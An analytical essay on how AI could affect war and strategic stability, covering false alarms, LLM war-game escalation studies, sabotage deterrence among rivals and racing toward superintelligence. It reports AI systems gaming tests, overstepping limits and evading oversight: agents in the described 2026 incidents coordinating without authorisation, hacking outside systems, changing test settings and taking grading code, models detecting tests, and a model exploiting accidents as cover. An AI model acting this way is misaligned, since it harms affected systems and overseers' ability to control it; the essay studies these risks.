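On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Instead of passing on the warning as genuine, he waited for other evidence, and none came. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

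Petrov drew on his idea of how the Americans would start a nuclear war, something the satellites could not measure. But he had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so saying that he alone prevented a war is an exaggeration. One good decision also does not show that most officers would overrule a machine.

American soldiers did the opposite in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for much of his career, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The army had taken the automatic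 mode from an older system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less that it could misidentify.

The Patriot misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target and found the F/A-18 instead.

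American Patriots engaged 11 targets in that war and hit nine real missiles and the two friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, so 18% of the targets they engaged were friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days, against nine missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter. The Patriots therefore made about one fatal mistake per 20,000 flights. Because real attacks are so rare, a system can classify nearly everything correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

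Hawley blames the army more than the software. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army shortened training, used less experienced crews and taught them to trust the system. He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", even if someone is at the controls.

The shootings didn't widen the war, because the victims were allies who could ask what had happened and believe the answer. Removing the automation was also risky. After the second shooting, the air force took away the crews' authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, though no more came after the change. Hawley still supports automatic fire against a large salvo, which would overwhelm human operators.

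In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot air-defense system, but *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Until investigators settle the cause, the incident is weak evidence about automation.

### Machines reacting to machines

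The usual example of automated systems triggering each other comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. American regulators reported that before this "flash crash", an investment company had started using a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose and ignored the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

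An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the fall. But the episode shows that programs following simple rules can together produce a result that none of their designers wanted and that testing each program alone would not have revealed.

Rival armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt both sides, and they cannot undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades. But ships and aircraft move much more slowly than share orders, so officers have more time to notice that something is wrong. The comparison with trading fits cyberattacks and radar jamming best, since software can carry out both in a fraction of a second.

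The Iraq war provided a small military example of the problem. After the Tornado was lost, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, MIT Technology Review reported. The pilot's equipment had warned him that a missile battery was tracking him. Both systems belonged to the American armed forces, which could have tested them together, whereas the United States and China cannot test their systems with each other's.

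### AI in nuclear warning and command

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than half that time. After officers detect and check a launch, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide what to do.

At different points in this process, AI could classify flashes in satellite images, combine them with other intelligence to assess whether an enemy is preparing to attack, or draw up and rank possible responses. It could also steer nuclear weapons without a crew or, in the extreme case, order a launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise and still use software to select the information its leaders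 see.

The Soviet Union tried something similar in the early 1980s. The KGB used a computer model to weigh tens of thousands of military, political and economic facts and estimate how likely the United States was to launch a surprise attack. The KGB required its officers abroad to report warning signs, and some reported signs they did not believe in. The computer made the requested reports look precise. According to a declassified American review, the programme probably made Soviet leaders more fearful.

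Another difficulty is that real attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be ten for every real one. Now suppose a crisis convinces a president that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000. With the original system, ten out of eleven alarms would be real. Whether to believe an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely the president already thinks the enemy is to attack, which better satellites cannot settle.

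Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on, so they would have to rely on simulations and missile tests. Rendall and colleagues add that such a model might miss things people grasp intuitively.

### The dead hand

The semi-automatic launch system that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union is called Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand". It entered service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, it works in these steps:

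1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it detects explosions and has lost contact, a small group of officers in a deep bunker gains the authority to launch.
5. The officers fire special rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

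By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. There is no good public evidence that Russia has added modern AI to it or removed the officers.

Perimeter can make a nuclear war less likely. A leader who trusts it can ignore an uncertain alarm like the one in 1983, because Russia could still strike back if the alarm were real. But if Perimeter were already switched on, a single accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure might together look like the destruction of Moscow. The decision would then fall to a few officers who could not ask anyone whether war had started. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, which made it less of a deterrent.

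Automation might also appeal to a state that wants to frighten an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. A threat is more frightening if the state making it cannot easily call it off, but that also makes an accident harder to stop.

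### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments to see whether the models escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional countries and had one model play all eight in each simulation. The countries acted for 14 simulated days and could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, one of them free of conflict.

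All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. They also kept enlarging their armed forces, although disarming would have brought political benefits. Their use of nuclear weapons differed greatly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, did so in about 7% and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

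These models are now old, and the researchers called their experiment a proof of concept. Some of the fictional countries had instructions to challenge the existing order, so the countries' aims conflicted even in the peaceful starting situation.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought such findings had caused too much alarm. They repeated the conflict-free situation with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and ended its nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Careful users can therefore reduce escalation, but if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate less, a commander's aggressive wording might make it escalate more. The game also didn't measure whether countries that escalated less achieved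 their aims, so a country could have scored well by giving in.

#### Comparison with human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and asked them to advise an American president in a war game about a confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the second part of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams of experts in the same crisis.

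GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10 and for GPT-4o it was 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than people to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically, but all three models also preferred to hold fire unless fired upon. Payne later summarised the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people, a stronger claim than these mixed results support.

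The simulated discussions were also less useful than real ones. The researchers found a "farcical harmony" in them, and the models' choices hardly changed even when the imaginary advisers were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths". A president who used such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would not hear the objections that make such debates useful.

#### Nuclear crises with newer models

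Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose an action that could differ from the one it announced. The table shows how far each model escalated.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
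|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or other signals | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of large-scale nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. When a model took a nuclear step, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by showing restraint, but it won six of eight games with deadlines and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

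The game's rules probably explain much of the escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. A real leader who behaved this way would have to live in the country after the war.

The accidents in Payne's games are more informative about unwanted wars. When a player chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out attacks. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still drastic step. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. Claude once wrote that an unintended escalation might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

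Escalation also depended on which models played each other. In the same alliance crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of large-scale nuclear strikes within 16 turns, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. A government that tested a model only against itself could badly misjudge how it would behave against a rival's model. This comparison rests on single games, though, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

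#### Why the results differ

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less use of nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to choose responses to crises written by experts, and repeated every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened to use nuclear weapons more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

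Payne's results differ partly because he counted games instead of decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with both players making a choice each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and each side's escalation provoking the other. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its answers to single questions were a poor guide to what it would do in a long contest.

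The advice also often changed when the questions were repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

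### From simulated governments to real ones

These games are better evidence about software that might advise governments than about governments themselves. The Rivera, Payne and Jensen studies had no human players for comparison, and the experts who played in Lamparth's study knew that nobody would die. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, yet most of Payne's simulated games included at least one nuclear attack, which is a reason to doubt that the models behaved like real leaders.

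The instability of the models' answers is more worrying because it does not depend on the scenario being realistic. An official who asks a question once cannot know that the same model would have answered differently a minute later. They might then treat a chance result as expert advice, much as the Patriot crews treated false tracks as missiles.

A military system would also have its own instructions, secret documents and access to other software, any of which could change its behaviour. Jensen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the complete systems that governments use, and to study people and models together, since a model's bad recommendation matters only if someone acts on it. The stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since these studies won't necessarily give steadier advice. In Jensen's study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis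 questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

### Do arms races cause wars?

An incident could lead to war even without an arms race. Researchers have spent decades trying to find out whether an arms race makes such incidents more dangerous.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because Wallace counted the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of countries. Paul Diehl re-examined the data in 1983 with different rules and found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars had begun without such a build-up.

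Susan Sample later found that military build-ups did make a dispute more likely to become a war, but that the connection largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, because they make war between major powers so destructive. In 2005, Douglas Gibler and his colleagues found that arms races between long-standing rivals made both disputes and wars more likely.

Even a strong statistical connection would not prove that weapons cause wars, because countries also buy weapons when they expect to fight. The historical record is mixed. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 after their naval race, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly.

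Most of this research measures military budgets, soldiers or ships, and none of it covers a race in AI. Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races to invent better weapons were less likely to end in war than races to build more of them, because a new invention gives both sides a fresh start, while numerical races grow more expensive until one side gives up or fights. By that argument, competition over AI models might be safer than a race to stockpile drones. But Huntington was not considering software that can change in a day. If rivals disagree about who is ahead in AI, both may expect to win a war, and a government that fears falling behind may consider a preventive attack.

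The record therefore suggests that an arms race between rivals probably adds some danger, especially when they already have a dispute, but that most of the danger comes from the rivalry itself.

### How AI could steady a crisis

People have caused many crises without AI because they panic, get tired, and mistake an enemy's accidents for hostile acts. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in a 2025 essay, *Racing Toward Clarity*, that developing artificial general intelligence faster could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, list her among the scholars who think AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. AI could also help countries check whether their rivals were keeping to arms control agreements.

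AI could also reduce the risk of an unwanted war, most simply by improving warning systems. In 1983, a modern image-recognition system might have told sunlight from missile engines, so that Petrov would not have had to guess. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If a president has ten minutes to decide, and software confirms or rejects a launch in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes to think. Faster software shortens the decision only if the government uses the saved time to act sooner.

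Drones can also reduce the pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared a strike, then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate when the drone had no crew. He might have gone ahead if Iran had shot down a piloted aircraft. But governments may send drones where they would never risk a pilot, and so create more incidents.

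Payne's games give some support to the idea that AI could reduce misperception. In one, Claude identified that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it backed away. In another, it accurately described the same kind of spiral but escalated anyway to avoid looking weak, which shows that understanding a security dilemma is not enough to escape one.

A government can't prove its peaceful intentions by trusting its own software. If an American system correctly judged a Chinese exercise to be harmless, it would calm officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing would still have to decide what American forces were doing, using a different system and different information. AI is most likely to stabilize a crisis if it gives both sides evidence they can check and leaves them time to talk about it.

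## Could the race for the most powerful AI end in an attack or in loss of control?

Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to dominate all the others. If governments come to believe this, a country falling behind might attack the leading country's laboratories and data centres before it can finish building superintelligence. Or the leading country might neglect safety to finish first, and build a system that nobody can control.

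Some people proposed similar attacks early in the nuclear age. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both went on to build large arsenals. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

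### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They and Schmidt think that a rival's superintelligence project threatens other governments even if the rival keeps control of its AI, because it may gain the power to disarm everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect other governments to sabotage any project that seems close to success, and they think no government should try to win outright, since all of them can foresee the sabotage. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

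They describe several levels of interference, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Spy on developers' messages, phones and offices.
2. Secretly damage a model during training, or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly use cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Attack or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

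They think cyberattacks would probably be enough and that a country could not protect a large project for long. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this standoff already exists, but governments need to keep it stable. They want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a laboratory for the start of a wider war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and rivals to allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will delay superintelligence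 while governments work out how to inspect each other's projects.

### Would the threat work?

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own estimate for each:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
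| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The three probabilities are one analyst's guesses, and increasing each by ten percentage points would raise the result to about 39%. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has no other way to compete.

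A RAND researcher is more doubtful, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, which everyone can recognise as a single event, AI progress tends to be gradual, so a country could add chips and lengthen its training runs without doing anything dramatic.

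Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew it never would. He also expects AI to take months or years to go from automating AI research to dominating the world, which would give Chinese spies time to notice. But he says many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence at all, so they could follow American progress closely and still misjudge what it meant.

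Secret sabotage is a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are so unpredictable that a company might not realise someone had damaged its model. The company would then have no reason to stop, and would probably train the model again. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a precedent, destroyed centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued.

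The strategy also conflicts with computer security, because it works only if rivals can spy on a project and disable it. Delaney accepts this, and says that people who favour the standoff should oppose the strictest security for AI companies. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a laboratory that Chinese spies can easily enter may be easy for criminals to enter too.

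### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

People fear a rival's superintelligence largely because they think it could make a nuclear power helpless. James Fearon disputes that idea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that an attacker could safely conquer a nuclear-armed country only by destroying nearly all of its nuclear weapons at once or stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

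To destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and each attempt was independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. On average, three weapons would survive. They could destroy three cities, and few leaders would accept that loss for a victory.

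The defender could also make the attacker's problem harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command system from outside networks, and giving its crews printed tables of secret codes. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and a superintelligence with no information about the toss could not predict the result. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

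Fearon argues that nuclear weapons protect even weak countries. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by taking a greater risk of nuclear war. Before nuclear weapons, conflicts between countries were more like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that came second in AI could still resist invasion or blackmail, so it would have much less reason to race or attack. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

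Fearon admits that he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, and he has no settled view on the danger of AI acting by itself. Some of his countermeasures would also be dangerous. A missile that needs no further instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back if the launch was a mistake. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could cause a war if someone found them or if one went off by accident.

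Fearon doubts that people can say much about a superintelligence whose abilities they cannot imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They note that nobody could have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They also argue that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

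### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in all of them. They judged that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more likely to attack to remain the only one with it than a state without AGI was to attack to stop a rival from getting it first. If they are right, people who worry only about an attack by a lagging China are overlooking the risk that the United States might attack after developing AGI first.

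The difference arises partly because a country that is behind would be attacking an opponent with intact nuclear forces over a technology that might never work. A country with AGI would already know what the technology could do, and might expect it to help with the attack.

In the same RAND collection as Fearon, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They could let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would spoil that plan. China's best models are only months behind the American ones, so this would be a reasonable gamble unless a lead of a few months proved decisive.

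Countries at war already treat data centres as targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the war had already started, so the attacks are weak evidence that a country would start a war with a nuclear power to slow its AI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This is almost the reverse of mutual sabotage, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race. Resilience seems safer if the main danger is a war, because it gives an attacker less reason to strike. But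 if the main danger is an American company losing control of its AI, resilience would make it harder for other countries to stop the company in time.

### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is where fears about AI are most likely to contribute to a war. China claims it as its territory, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would defend the island. Taiwanese factories also make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The biggest manufacturer, TSMC, supplies Nvidia and most of Nvidia's American competitors. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

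If Chinese leaders feared American superintelligence, they could cut off the supply of new chips by blockading Taiwan or destroying its factories, without attacking American soil. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so China might lose less than the United States would. But this would be a slow and clumsy form of sabotage. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a project close to success could continue. China's own economy would suffer badly, and the United States might go to war anyway.

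It is easier to imagine China attacking Taiwan for reasons that predate the AI race, and the war then spreading to the AI industry. Mueller notes that either power might strike the other's AI industry in such a war, to weaken its opponent or force it to give in. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. AI might also make an invasion more tempting. Fearon says better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war, although the United States could make this harder by moving and hiding its forces.

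Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home. This would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan, but it might also make the island seem less worth defending.

### How racing could lead to loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would be dangerous even if nobody attacked, because it would make advanced AI harder to align. Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it seems to do what they want. The model may find unintended ways to get the reward. Developers can see what it does but usually not why, so it might behave well in training and differently afterwards. The best models can often detect tests, and some behave differently during them, which makes good results less reassuring. An AI could harm people without hating them, because having more resources and being hard to switch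 off would help it achieve almost any goal.

#### Less time

Like the racing models, their argument assumes that safety work slows development, so a race would leave less time for alignment research and draw people and money away from it. The loss of time would matter most if AI began to do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. If this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take one year. Unless AI also sped up safety research, a safety method that took two years to perfect would be ready only after 20 years' worth of AI development.

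It might, and a cautious developer could have many copies of its AI work on alignment. But a developer in a close race would be tempted to use them to make the next model stronger. If the safety methods failed late in the process, there might be no way to try again.

#### More secrecy

Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make developers more secretive, so that outsiders find fewer faults and the public knows less about the risks. So far this has been only partly true. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and American companies published accounts of some serious failures in 2026. Secrecy would probably increase if governments took over the leading projects, as the US government did with the atomic bomb.

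#### Less cooperation

A race would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Yet rivals can share safety measures, because neither wants the other to have a disastrous accident. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues mention, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without permission. Sharing may be more difficult with AI, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for both civilian and military work, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

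#### More willingness to gamble

Finally, leaders may accept a larger risk when they fear defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". Before the first atomic test, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and a 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times as high.

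Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could decide to take such a risk. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as human extinction, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5%.

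Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it. This problem would exist even without hostility between countries, but a race gives each developer a reason to hurry.

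People could also lose control gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armed forces that hand one decision after another to AI because they would otherwise be slower than an enemy that uses it. Each step might be sensible, yet the armed forces could end up unable to fight without the software or to overrule it in time. Competition would be the main cause, since an army with no enemy could keep its slower human staff.

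Rivalry would also give an escaped AI potential allies. The researcher Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggested that such an AI might send copies of its source code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. A weak government with little to lose might accept.

### The 2026 break-outs

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the incident Amodei later used to argue for pacing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its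 own research computers, changed a test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

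These incidents are good evidence that current alignment methods fail in ways that researchers had predicted. The OpenAI agents sought information about their scores, much as one would expect from systems trained to pursue rewards. They also worked together in large numbers without permission. But they were taking a hacking test, which is when an AI is most likely to hack. Nobody has reported that any of the models in these incidents tried to escape human control permanently. Anthropic's testers had told its models something false, which may explain their behavior as much as misalignment does.

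The Anthropic incidents may be the most relevant to war, because soldiers often train on software that imitates a real battle. An AI agent that kept treating a real operation as an exercise could attack a real network, or continue after its commander had noticed the mistake and the enemy had started to respond.

It is much harder to say how far competition was to blame. No public evidence shows that fear of China caused anyone to skip a safeguard. Anthropic's faulty connection was an ordinary mistake that a company without rivals could also make. The habit of chasing rewards comes from a training method that a developer without rivals would probably use too.

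Commercial competition probably had some influence. Customers pay for agents that keep working on a difficult task until they succeed, so companies want to build them, but that persistence can turn into recklessness. A company with no rivals might also have spent longer testing its isolation before running 1,200 agents at once. Four competing companies had similar failures within a few months, so a single careless team is unlikely to be the cause, but it is unclear whether the shared cause was commercial pressure or the shared method of training. Military competition had even less to do with what happened, although the same kinds of agents are now entering military networks.

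### When racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would make an escaped superintelligence both more likely and more dangerous. Rivals could match gradual improvements, so such an advantage would probably require a sudden jump in AI ability, which would leave developers the least time to check that their controls still worked.

Secrecy would not solve the problem of preventive attack either. If China could steal American research, it would keep pace and the United States would gain no decisive lead. If it could not, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without much risk of war only under one of three conditions:

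- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- Its rivals don't know how far its project has advanced. This is unlikely, because such a project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race must be close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

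Even if a country avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of its superintelligence would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. The United States might therefore lose its democracy after winning a race against China that it had justified as a defense of democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their assurance game with simple payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than about 11%, so a country could keep to an agreement despite serious doubts about its rival.

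This result depends on the chosen payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would have to be at least 50% sure that the other would show restraint. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

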